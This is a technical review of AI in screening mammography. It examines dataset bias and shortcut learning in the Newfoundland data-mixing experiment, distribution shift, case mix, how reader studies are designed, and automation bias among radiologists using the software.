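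## Dataset bias: the Newfoundland mixing experiment and who is missing from the data

Screening data contain few cancers, so developers are tempted to add cases from public collections. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tried this with mammograms from the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*. The added cases made their network worse at finding cancer in local women.

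The general problem is distribution shift, a difference between the images that developers trained a system on and the images that clinics give it. The two sets can differ in case mix, meaning how many women have cancer and how visible their tumours are. They can also differ in equipment, image processing, and the women's age, breast density and ethnicity.

### The Newfoundland collection

The local data are 5,997 examinations from the provincial screening programme, described in *Full Field Digital Mammography Dataset from a Population Screening Program* (Kendall, Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues, 2024). All were taken on one model of GE machine. In 4,332 of them, the radiologist saw nothing suspicious and no cancer appeared in the next two years. In 1,516, the radiologist recalled the woman and further tests cleared her. In the remaining 149, a biopsy confirmed cancer.

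Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues report that 1.29% of cases, or 149 of 5,997, were positive. But 149 of 5,997 is 2.5%, which matches the counts in the dataset paper, so the 1.29% figure is a mistake.

Kendall and colleagues present the collection as having a realistic mix of cases. The mix is much more realistic than that of CBIS-DDSM, but 25 cancers per 1,000 examinations is nearly three times the English detection rate and almost five times the American one. Radiologists had recalled 28% of the cases, compared with 10.3% in Onega and colleagues' American data. Unless recall in Newfoundland was extraordinarily high, the collection is not an unselected sample of the women screened there.

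### Adding cases from China and from old American film

The network had an encoder, which turns a mammogram into a list of numbers, and a smaller final layer, which turns that list into a score. The encoder was an EfficientNet-B5, a standard CNN that an earlier project called Mammo-CLIP had pretrained on mammograms. The researchers froze the encoder's weights and trained only the final layer, so any change in the results had to come from the data used to train that layer.

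A program cropped every image to the breast, blacked out the background, flipped right breasts to face the same way as left ones, and rescaled the pixel values so that the darkest was 0 and the brightest was 1. The researchers assigned 70% of the women to training, 10% to validation and 20% to the test set.

The researchers first trained the final layer on Newfoundland data alone. They then retrained it with extra positive cases from CMMD (digital mammograms from 1,775 Chinese patients), CBIS-DDSM, or both. Every normal mammogram still came from Newfoundland, and the test set did not change.

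| Training data | AUC on the Newfoundland test set (95% confidence interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 (0.686 to 0.785) | 66% | 66% |
| Newfoundland and CMMD positives | 0.644 (0.582 to 0.703) | 55% | 63% |
| Newfoundland and CBIS-DDSM positives | 0.640 (0.576 to 0.695) | 55% | 66% |
| Newfoundland and both | 0.620 (0.550 to 0.684) | 53% | 66% |

The researchers chose a threshold using the Newfoundland-only network and kept it for the others. At that threshold, adding the extra cases lowered sensitivity by 11 to 13 percentage points and did not improve specificity. All three falls in AUC were statistically significant after correction for three comparisons. The three mixed versions are within 0.024 of one another, too close to support Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues' conclusion that the harm grows with each added source.

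The test set is small, with only about 30 women with cancer (a fifth of 149). The researchers scored each image separately, as if it came from a different woman, and they acknowledge that this makes their p-values somewhat too low. The intervals in the table are too narrow for the same reason.

Some of the images may also be mislabelled. The interval around 0.737 is about as wide as one would expect with 130 positive images, a fifth of the 652 images from women with cancer. This suggests that every image from these women was labelled as cancer. But the 652 images are split almost evenly between right and left breasts, and most women with breast cancer have it on one side only. About half of the "cancer" images in the test set therefore probably show a breast without a tumour, and a network that correctly gave them low scores would be penalised. This would lower all four AUCs and may partly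 explain why even the best is far below the pooled 0.890 in Ciurescu and colleagues' review. It does not explain why adding cases made performance worse.

### What the network may have learned

To look for a cause, Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues kept the encoder and the image preparation and trained a new final layer to identify which collection an image came from. The average AUC over the three collections was 0.9998, and for each collection at least 98.8% of the answers were correct. Cropping and rescaling had not removed the traces of film grain, scanner and processing software. They compare this with a 2018 study of chest X-rays, in which a program could recognise the hospital almost perfectly but worked poorly at other hospitals.

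A network that can tell where an image came from can learn to use its origin as a shortcut for diagnosis. Suppose a training set has 4,000 local normal mammograms, 100 local cancers and 1,500 imported cancers. The rule "imported means cancer" correctly labels 1,500 of the 1,600 cancers and all 4,000 normal mammograms, which gives an accuracy of 98% and an AUC of 0.97 on the training data. Among local women, the rule finds no cancers, and its AUC is 0.5 because every local mammogram gets the same score.

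Training pushes a network towards such a rule because it lowers the total penalty, and most of the positive cases behind that penalty are imported. Weights that respond to film grain or a particular scanner's contrast reduce the penalty quickly, and by much more than weights that respond to the faint signs separating 100 local cancers from 4,000 local normal cases. Showing the network equal or fixed numbers of positive and negative cases does not help. In the Newfoundland experiment, each training step used 80 images, 20 of them positive. With the imaginary training set, about 19 of those 20 would still be imported.

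One result in the same paper seems to conflict with this explanation. The researchers also tested the mixed networks on mixed test sets, where some positive cases were imported and all normal ones were local. A network that had learned "imported means cancer" should do extremely well there. For example, a mixed test set might combine the 130 local positive images with a fifth of CMMD's images, about 740. If the network ranked every Chinese image above every normal one and kept its AUC of 0.644 on the local cancers, its overall AUC would be about 0.95. The researchers report 0.653. Unless the mixed test set had very few imported cases, the final layer seems to have made little use of the information about origin, even though it was available.

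The drop may also have occurred because the imported images outnumbered the local ones in training. If all 3,712 CMMD images joined the roughly 460 local positive images in the training set, only about two of the 20 positive images in each step would be local. The final layer would then learn mostly from the lesions of patients who already had a diagnosis, and the researchers note that many of these lesions are clearly visible.

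The labels may also have conflicted. CMMD and CBIS-DDSM both include benign lesions that looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, and the paper calls the added cases cancers in some places and abnormal in others. If they included benign lesions, the network learned to flag benign lumps in imported images, whereas the width of the interval implies that the 1,516 false alarms in the local data did not count as positive.

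Adding normal mammograms from the same hospitals as the imported cancers would break the link between origin and label, and would show how much of the harm came from the model using that link as a shortcut. The experiment could not do this because neither external collection includes normal mammograms. It also covered only one province, with one type of machine, and used a single encoder that could not adapt to the new images. Training the whole network might give a different result. The experiment is good evidence that adding cancers from other collections can harm a model's performance, but weaker evidence about why.

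### Equipment and image processing

Networks trained on mixtures of film and digital mammograms had shown similar problems earlier. Hwang, Trivedi and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of multi-source data augmentation on performance of convolutional neural networks*, trained three networks of different depths on digital mammograms from Emory University in Atlanta, then trained them again after adding more than twice as many film images. All the tests used digital images from Emory. The AUC fell from 0.918 to 0.776 in the shallowest network, from 0.870 to 0.860 in the middle one and from 0.904 to 0.873 in the deepest.

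The researchers report margins of error of about 0.003, which are much too small for a test set of 493 images. A margin of 0.03 is more realistic, so chance could explain the fall of 0.010 but not the fall of 0.142.

Unlike the Newfoundland experiment, this one included normal film images, so an image's source alone did not reveal whether it was abnormal. But the curators of CBIS-DDSM had converted the abnormal film images to a modern format, while Hwang and colleagues converted the normal ones from the original DDSM files with different software. A network could have told the two groups apart by traces of the conversion. The definition of "abnormal" also differed between sources. An Emory mammogram counted as abnormal if a radiologist's final assessment was suspicious, and a film mammogram if the woman had had a biopsy. Hwang and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effect of the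 labels from that of the images.

The make of mammography machine can also be correlated with cancer within a single dataset. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) describes a case-control set heavily enriched with cancers. Philips machines had imaged 39% of the women with cancer but only 19% of the healthy women, and GE machines had imaged the rest. In that set, a woman imaged on a Philips machine was about twice as likely to have cancer as one imaged on a GE machine. In the paper's separate screening cohort, the two makes were almost equally common among women with and without cancer. A network trained on the case-control set could raise its score there by recognising the manufacturer, but this would not help it in screening.

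Networks often perform poorly on images from datasets they were not trained on. Wang and colleagues tested six networks on four datasets in 2020, according to a summary in *BreastNet18*. They trained the networks on DDSM, alone or pooled with other images. The networks did well on validation images from the same source as the training data, but their AUCs on unseen datasets ranged from 0.44, which is worse than chance, to 0.65.

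*Innovative Multi-View Strategies for AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (Abdikenov, Zhaksylyk and colleagues, 2025) used six collections and left one out of training at a time. One of its methods trains a separate network for each of the two views and averages their scores. The table compares this method's AUC with and without other images from the test collection in the training data.

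| Test collection | AUC with some of the collection in training | AUC with none |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| VinDr-Mammo, Vietnam | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| CSAW-CC, Sweden | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| KAU-BCMD, Saudi Arabia | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| RSNA challenge | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The AUC is lower on unseen data in every row, and the average falls from 0.66 to 0.53. But these networks were weak to begin with. The researchers shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, a size at which individual calcifications disappear. They also counted 6,731 Newfoundland images as "abnormal", but only 652 images in that collection come from women with cancer. Most of the rest must come from women whose recall was a false alarm, so the test there mainly measured whether a network could predict a recall.

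Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues cite this work as showing that AUC fell from 0.905 on INbreast to 0.621 on the Newfoundland data. The comparison is wrong, because Abdikenov and colleagues did not use INbreast and the two figures come from different networks. VGG19 scored 0.905 when trained and tested on four pooled collections, while ResNet18 scored 0.621 on Newfoundland images it had not been trained on. With some Newfoundland images in its training data, ResNet18 scored 0.40. A score that far below chance suggests a fault in the experiment more than a difficult dataset.

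### Case mix

The 0.905 result also shows how the choice of cases can inflate a network's measured performance. Abdikenov and colleagues obtained it after dropping Newfoundland and CSAW-CC, the two collections on which their networks did worst. They suspected that the images were poor or the labels inconsistent. But these are the two collections that their list describes as population screening, so they had removed the data most like the intended use.

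CMMD, one of the four remaining collections, has no normal cases and supplied 748 of the 3,370 abnormal images in the test set. A program that gave CMMD images a high score and every other image the same lower score would have an AUC of about 0.61 without detecting any sign of cancer. The researchers did not check how much of the 0.905 came from recognising CMMD images.

The choice of images also affects results within a single collection. Velarde, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Networks for Mammography*, ran publicly available networks on public datasets. Earlier results on CBIS-DDSM had come from a selected part of it, and AUCs fell from about 0.85 to 0.7 on the complete collection. The machines and hospitals were the same, so the choice of images alone accounted for the drop.

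External validation can also give a better result than an internal test for reasons unrelated to the network. In *Deep Learning-Based Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography*, Chamveha, Chaiyungyuen and colleagues (2025) trained a system on mammograms from Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok. Its AUC was 0.89 on 9,421 new cases from the same hospital and 0.94 on 761 cases from two other hospitals, although systems do not normally improve on unfamiliar machines.

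The rise probably came from the composition of the test sets, because the outside cases were easier. Radiologists grade mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS, where 3 means probably benign, 5 means highly suggestive of cancer and 6 means proven cancer. Among the cases that radiologists had classed as suspicious or malignant, 56% had a grade of 5 or 6 in the outside set, against 17% at Siriraj. The Siriraj set also contained 315 cases of grade 3, while the outside set had two. Suspicious or malignant cases made up 49% of the outside set and 16% of the Siriraj set, but prevalence does not affect an AUC.

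Other measures were lower at the outside hospitals. Radiologists accepted 89.3% of the system's results on the outside cases, compared with 96.7% on a set of biopsy-confirmed cases, and users at the outside hospitals rated the system less easy to use. Chamveha and colleagues' study shows that the system can separate obvious cancers from normal and benign cases at two more Thai hospitals, but its accuracy in ordinary screening there is unknown.

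### Correcting the shift

The Newfoundland experiment is evidence that the simplest remedy, rescaling every image to the same brightness range, is not enough. Rescaling matches the darkest and brightest pixels across images but leaves differences in noise, sharpness and the distribution of greys in between.

A more ambitious approach changes the training so that the network cannot depend on the style of one scanner. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MammoDG*, built such a method for mammograms from several manufacturers. It relies partly on the average and spread of the values in each feature map, which reflect contrast and brightness as well as anatomy. The method mixes these statistics between two images:

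new average = m × (average of image A) + (1 − m) × (average of image B),

where m is a random number between 0 and 1. The spread gets the same treatment. Suppose a feature map from image A has an average of 10 and a spread of 2, the map from image B has 20 and 4, and m is 0.75. The new average is 12.5 and the new spread is 2.5. A value of 14 in image A, two spreads above its average, becomes 17.5, which is still two spreads above. The pattern in the image survives, but its style now lies between those of the two scanners.

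The network then learns to produce similar internal descriptions for the original and altered versions of a suspicious patch, and different ones for patches from women without cancer. Each training step uses equal numbers of images from each source. Yang and colleagues report that the method beat existing networks by a large margin on three datasets that supplied training images and on two that did not. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the method's developers, and the two unseen datasets cannot represent every scanner a clinic might own.

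Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues suggest domain-adversarial training, among other options. A second part of the network is trained to predict the source of each image, and the encoder is penalised whenever the prediction is correct, so it learns to discard information about origin. This is risky if all the imported images are cancers, because the encoder may then discard signs of cancer along with signs of origin. The method needs both cancers and normal cases from each source, and a dataset that has them already avoids the worst of the bias.

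Retraining on local data avoids guessing what a new clinic's images will look like. In *BreastScreen South Australia (BSSA) screening mammography dataset*, Condon, Trinh and colleagues (2024) describe past mammograms from a public screening programme that they used to test and then retrain two networks from New York University. Retraining needs local cancers with reliable follow-up, and a small programme may take years to collect them. A clinic can also reset the operating threshold, as was necessary for Google's system in the English health service. A new threshold can restore the intended recall rate but does not improve the AUC.

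### Who is missing from the data

Kendall and colleagues assume that the women in the Newfoundland collection are of European descent. Canadian guidelines cover ages 50 to 70, so the collection is of little use for checking how a system works on women in their forties, whom American clinics also screen. Other collections are narrow too. The collections that Kendall and colleagues review, together with those of Abdikenov and colleagues, come from North America, Europe, Australia, China, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, and none is from Africa, South Asia or Latin America. The Emory collection is more racially diverse than is usual within a country, since 42% of its patients are Black and 39% are White.

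A network may perform differently across populations because their breast density differs. Radiologists classed 72% of the mammograms in Chamveha and colleagues' Thai development data as heterogeneously or extremely dense, compared with about 45% in Onega and colleagues' American data. Dense tissue can hide or mimic a tumour, so a system trained mostly on fatty breasts may miss more cancers and raise more false alarms in Thailand. This would appear as a difference by ethnicity even if ethnicity itself had no effect. Age and equipment could also contribute to such a difference, since younger women have denser breasts on average and hospitals that serve different communities may own different machines.

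*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) tried to separate these influences by testing networks on small patches of mammograms and accounting for race, age, density and type of finding together. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities. Density did affect false alarms, and architectural distortion made a miss more likely even after allowing for the other factors. Because the networks only classified preselected patches, the results cannot show whether a system that searches whole mammograms misses more cancers in some groups.

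Hwang and colleagues did find a difference by race. When they added film images to the training data, the AUC fell by 0.06 to 0.11 among Asian women and by 0.02 to 0.08 among White women. Black and White women make up 81% of the Emory collection, so if the test set had a similar make-up, it contained fewer than 100 images of Asian women. In a sample that small, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

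Most subgroup comparisons have too few cancers to detect a gap, so a result of "no significant difference" is hard to interpret. If a system finds 85% of cancers in one group of women and 75% in another, a study needs about 250 cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of significance. The entire Newfoundland collection has 149 cancers. At the English rate of 9 cancers per 1,000 women, finding 250 means screening more than 27,000 women from each group.

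The British ARIES study (2025) had far more data, with 306,839 past screening examinations from three regions. Its researchers ran a commercial system on these examinations and simulated using it as the second reader. The simulated arrangement was non-inferior to two human readers in every age, breast density and ethnic group they examined. This is reassuring about replacing a reader, but it does not mean that the system is equally accurate in all groups. If human readers already miss more cancers in one group, software that misses just as many there would still be non-inferior.

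Even a study of this size gives limited information about how well the system works for small minorities. At 9 cancers per 1,000 examinations, it would include about 2,800 cancers in total, with around 80 in an ethnic group making up 3% of the women. The system's sensitivity in that group would have a margin of error of about plus or minus eight percentage points.

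## Reader studies: radiologists against the software and radiologists using it

In a reader study, radiologists read a fixed set of past mammograms for the experiment, with or without software, and researchers score their readings against known outcomes. The ARIES researchers instead used readings that radiologists had already made in ordinary screening.

Some reader studies test whether the software alone tells cancers from normal cases as well as radiologists do. Others test whether radiologists do better with the software than without it. A result from one kind of study does not settle the other question, though people often treat it as if it did. An accurate program does not help if radiologists dismiss its correct warnings, and a mediocre program can still help if it catches cancers that they overlook.

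### How researchers run a reader study

Reader studies use sets of examinations enriched with cancers, often including equal numbers of women with and without cancer. At the English rate of 9 cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist would otherwise have to read more than 8,000 examinations to see 75 cancers. Biopsies and follow-up show which women had cancer.

The readers then learn to use the software. In the arbitration study of Google's system, for example, 22 readers watched a ten-minute video and went through 100 practice cases that showed the program's decision beside the true answer, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

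Each reader normally reads every case twice, separated by a washout period meant to be long enough for them to forget individual mammograms. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), radiologists in Singapore read the mammograms of 500 women without software over six weeks. After a month's break, they read the same mammograms with software, in a new order, over another six weeks. Nobody told them that the set was enriched with cancer cases.

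If radiologists always read with the software second, any practice effect or change of habit between the sessions counts as an effect of the software. A crossover design deals with this by putting some of the software readings first and others second. *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (Dang, Chazard and colleagues, 2022) used this design with 12 radiologists, 314 mammograms and a four-week washout.

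Many researchers are less careful. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 reader studies of chest X-rays, CT and MRI. Washout periods ranged from a week to six months. Four studies had no washout period, and their readers revised their answers immediately. Another four reported no precaution against readers remembering cases. The median study had five or six readers and about 160 cases, and on average nearly half the cases were cancers. Zhao and colleagues had concerns about bias in half of the studies.

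In the analysis, each radiologist's suspicion scores give one AUC with the software and one without, and the researchers average the differences. Another panel of radiologists would have produced a different average, and so would another set of mammograms. A multi-reader, multi-case analysis therefore treats both as samples. In simplified form,

variance of the average gain = A/R + B/C + D/(R × C),

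where R is the number of readers and C the number of cases. A measures how much the gain differs between radiologists, B how much it differs between cases, and D covers the rest, such as a reader's inconsistency from one day to the next.

If the gain varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the choice of cases adds a standard error of 0.015, the margin of error is about ±0.038 with six readers and ±0.030 with 100, leaving out the small last term. Beyond a certain point, only more cases make the result much more precise. Researchers who ignored the variation between readers would report a margin of ±0.029 even with six, but their result would apply only to those six people.

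### The software on its own

In the best-known comparison, *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (2019), Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues ran one commercial system on 2,652 examinations, 653 of them with cancer. The examinations came from nine earlier reader studies in seven countries, which had been done for other purposes and included 28,296 readings by 101 radiologists. Each radiologist had read only the cases in their own study, so each examination had about 11 human readings on average.

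The software's AUC was 0.840 and the radiologists' average was 0.814, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.003 to 0.055. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 0.05 in advance, so they could conclude that the software was not worse than the average radiologist by more than that margin. They could not conclude that it was better, because the interval included zero. The software had a higher AUC than 62 of the 101 radiologists (61.4%).

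*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of AI-Assisted Mammography* (Ciurescu, Ciupici-Cladovan and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of six reader studies in which software had an AUC of 0.87 and radiologists 0.81. *The top 100 most-cited articles on artificial intelligence in breast radiology* reports that Chen and colleagues compared a system with 552 readers in 2023 and found no difference.

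But a good average for the field does not guarantee that a particular product is good. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested a commercial system against five French radiologists with between one and 25 years of experience. The researchers set its threshold to match the radiologists' average sensitivity, and it reached 83.6% against their 84.3%. Its specificity was 71.5% against their 84.5%. (The paper's abstract gives 79.5% for the software, but in the results section that figure belongs to the final decisions that second readers made after the software's first reading.)

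The choice of cancers for the test set can also determine whether the software or the radiologists appear more accurate. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers 249,402 Danish screening examinations and 2,033 cancers, of which 27.4% were interval cancers and the rest were found at screening. The researchers set the software to the same sensitivity as the first human readers.

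| Cancers flagged | Software | First readers |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 1,166 | 1,252 |
| Interval cancers | 126 | 39 |
| Total | 1,292 | 1,291 |

On a test set made up only of cancers found at screening, the software would have a sensitivity of 79% and the first readers 85%. On the interval cancers alone, the software would have a sensitivity of 23% and the first readers 7%. Both comparisons are unfair because the first readers' own suspicions helped determine which cancers counted as found at screening, and the same readers had passed nearly all the interval cancers as normal. A test set built from a hospital's list of screening cancers therefore favors the human readers, while adding many missed cancers favors the software.

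### Radiologists using the software

In a second study from 2019, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues had 14 radiologists read 240 examinations with and without the software, and also tested the software alone. The radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89 when they used the software. The software alone also had an AUC of 0.89. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in mammography* reports that the gain from using the software was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the software's lead over unaided radiologists was not (p = 0.33).

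The p-values differ because the two comparisons are designed differently. Each radiologist read mammograms with and without the software, so differences in skill between radiologists largely cancel out of that comparison, but not when a single program is compared with a varied panel.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues (2025) used a newer version of a commercial system and tracked the readers' eye movements. Twelve radiologists from 10 institutions read the mammograms of 75 women with cancer and 75 without, according to HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography*. The AUC was about four points higher with the software, Hall (2025) reports, but sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ. With the software, the radiologists spent more of their time looking at suspicious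 areas and less on the rest of the breast.

An AUC can rise without a change in sensitivity or specificity because it is calculated from the whole range of suspicion scores, while the other two depend only on the decision to recall. For example, a radiologist who raises her score for a tumour from 70 to 90 improves her AUC if she gave a healthy woman 80, but her sensitivity and specificity stay the same if she would have recalled both women anyway. Gommers and colleagues' result is good evidence that the software helped radiologists rank the cases, but it does not show that they would find more cancers in a clinic.

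### Reading for an experiment and reading in a clinic

Radiologists read mammograms differently when half the women have cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared the original screening decisions for 758 women at the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm with new double readings of the same mammograms, first without software and, six weeks later, with it. Of these women, 379 were diagnosed with cancer within two years and 379 were healthy.

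| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, two readers and consensus | 61% | 98% |
| Reader study without software | 81% | 67% |
| Reader study with software | 75% | 86% |
| Software alone | 69% | 96% |

The researchers think that the readers gradually noticed how many cancers there were and unconsciously lowered their threshold for recall. If a faint sign is five times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women, a woman with this sign has about a 4% chance of cancer in a screening population with 9 cancers per 1,000 women. In a set where half the women have cancer, her chance is 83%, so recalling her is sensible. Psychologists have also found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) discusses in relation to mammography. In addition, a false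 alarm in an experiment doesn't lead to a woman receiving a letter or having a biopsy.

The software raised specificity by 19 points in the reader study, a gain that would have been impossible in the original screening, where specificity was already 98%. Most of the gain came from correcting the readers' tendency to recall too many women, which the experiment itself had produced. The developers had calibrated the software for ordinary screening, and using it moved the readers back towards that setting. With the software, the readers also found a net 23 fewer cancers, including 15 fewer invasive cancers of up to 15 millimetres and six fewer larger ones.

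The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Only three radiologists did the new readings, and two of them were among the paper's three authors. The radiologists had no earlier mammograms and no information about biopsies or symptoms.

Without earlier mammograms, radiologists mainly lose specificity, because they cannot see that a suspicious area has looked the same for years. *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists' observer performance?* reports an experiment in which eight radiologists recalled 64% of 36 cases without the earlier images and 27% with them. In another experiment, three radiologists had a specificity of 85.9% without them and 93.8% with them, and a sensitivity of 69.4% both times. A reader study that withholds earlier mammograms therefore removes some of the radiologists' usual advantage over software that never uses them.

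Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, compared radiologists' performance in the clinic and in the laboratory. Nine experienced radiologists re-read mammograms that they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average they had performed significantly better in the clinic, and they had differed less from one another there. If this holds generally, software that matches radiologists in a reader study has matched them at a lower level than they reach in the clinic, and the larger differences between readers in such studies leave more room for the software to help the weaker ones.

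Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, reported more favourable results for test sets in Australia. Ten readers re-read 200 of their own past cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between the clinic and the test sessions was 0.72 to 0.73 when readers had the earlier mammograms and 0.69 when they did not. Other readers who read one set twice under identical conditions agreed with themselves at only 0.77, so the test sessions came close to the highest agreement that could be expected.

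Soh and colleagues also found signs that readers did better in the test than in the clinic, the opposite of the laboratory effect. They point out that in two earlier studies, readers had extra images or computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the test.

The way Soh and colleagues chose their cases may also have contributed. A complete set contained ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the same reader had missed but colleagues had caught, so the reader's clinical sensitivity on the set was 50% by design. Readers new to one of these sets found 70% of the cancers on both readings. A reader who performed at that level would appear to improve from 50% in the clinic to 70% in the laboratory without reading any better.

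### When the software is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts them. Dratsch and colleagues tested for it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They told 27 radiologists that a new program would suggest a BI-RADS category, the standard grade of suspicion, for each of 50 mammograms. The program did not exist, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to win the readers' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that readers graded correctly, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how such software affects clinical reasoning.

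| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, but when the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, graded fewer than half the mammograms correctly. Dratsch told the RSNA, in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, that he had expected wrong suggestions to influence readers, especially the less experienced, but was surprised that they affected even the experts, though to a lesser extent.

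The experiment is convincing evidence that the bias exists but a poor measure of its size in practice. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a clinic would tolerate, and readers who kept seeing obvious errors might stop trusting the program. The experiment also compared mammograms with correct suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, rather than aided and unaided readings of the same mammograms. The gap may therefore partly reflect how much correct suggestions helped readers, as well as how much wrong ones misled them. A wrong BI-RADS category is also not always a missed cancer, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same decision.

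Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, avoided several of these problems by using a commercial program and its real mistakes. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without the software and again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The median reader found ten of these (71%) unaided and five or six (39%) with the software.

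On 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, by contrast, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% when they saw its marks. This may be because the program displayed marks with scores as low as 10 out of 100, and a low score may reassure readers. In an example reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the marks on a healthy woman's mammogram scored 35 and 10, and the number of readers who wanted to recall her fell from six to two. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used software from the same company but set the threshold for a flagged case at 40.

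Both changes would also appear if the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second session, when they always had the software. The eye-tracking data give some evidence of automation bias. Readers fixed their gaze less often on cancers that the software had missed, but the difference was small, at 0.44 against 0.47 fixations per second.

The effect on a whole programme depends on how often the software misses a cancer. If it misses 15% of cancers and readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on those, overall sensitivity falls by 4.8 points. To offset this, readers would have to gain 5.6 points on the other 85%. That is possible, but it is more than the three points Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues measured across all cancers in their 240 examinations. A second human reader without the software might recover some of the loss.

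Other experiments suggest that the effect varies with the reader and the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), false alarms cut the share of brain scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but had no effect on very experienced readers. Each group made only 30 readings per condition. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists sometimes became more or less confident without changing their grade. Their main reason was that they trusted the software more than their own judgement.

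### Countermeasures

Dratsch suggested displaying the software's confidence, teaching readers how it reaches its results, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Pesapane and colleagues tested a related idea, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026). Six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: unaided, with the software's grade, and with the grade plus a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the network. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the grades by one category. When the radiologists saw an altered grade before deciding, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without the heatmap and 17.8% with it.

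The heatmap may have helped less than this suggests. It always came in the third session, after the radiologists had seen the same mammograms twice. If the researchers altered only the grade, the heatmap still showed what the network had responded to, so a mismatch between the two could have exposed the planted error. A genuine mistake might not produce such a mismatch, because the grade and heatmap come from the same faulty calculation.

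Pesapane and colleagues recommend that radiologists record their own opinion before they see the software's, but their data give little support for this. When radiologists saw the software's wrong grade after their first reading, they changed a correct answer to match it in 33.9% of cases, nearly as often as they followed it when they saw it first (36.1%). A written first opinion could still help a clinic find out how often its readers change their minds and whether they are right to do so.

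Sossavi and colleagues found more encouraging behaviour in double reading. Four radiologists acted as second readers and saw the marks of a first reader, either a colleague or the software. The odds that they corrected a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the software. They did this mostly by removing its false alarms. Telling them whether the first reader was a person or a program raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. The final decisions were still less accurate when the software had read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because it had made so many more mistakes.

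Sossavi and colleagues reweighted their results to a population with 6 cancers per 1,000 women and estimated recall rates of 20.8% with the software as first reader and 16.8% with a human first reader. First readers in the Danish screening data recalled 2.8%. Reweighting corrects for the proportion of cancers in the set, but not for how radiologists behave when reading a set enriched with cancers or for how difficult its healthy cases are. The difference between the two estimated recall rates is more reliable than either rate alone.

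Al-Bazzaz and colleagues want reader studies done before clinics give radiologists the software as an assistant, because radiologists interact with it most in this role. The readings in Taib and colleagues' experiment took roughly ten hours, at about 30 seconds each. A live programme whose software missed 15% of cancers would have to screen about 10,000 women to include 14 missed cancers, and in England it could take three years for all of them to come to light. Researchers also could not deliberately give radiologists wrong advice about women waiting for a result. They can therefore use a reader study to find and drop a poor threshold or misleading display before a trial, but ten hours of readings cannot show how radiologists will respond to the software after a year of daily use.

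## Google's system in the English health service, and thresholds that had to be reset

Google's breast screening system has the longest public record of progress from tests on past mammograms towards use in a clinic. The record begins with *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020), which ran the software on a representative set of British mammograms and an American set enriched with cancers, and compared its decisions with those radiologists had made at the time.

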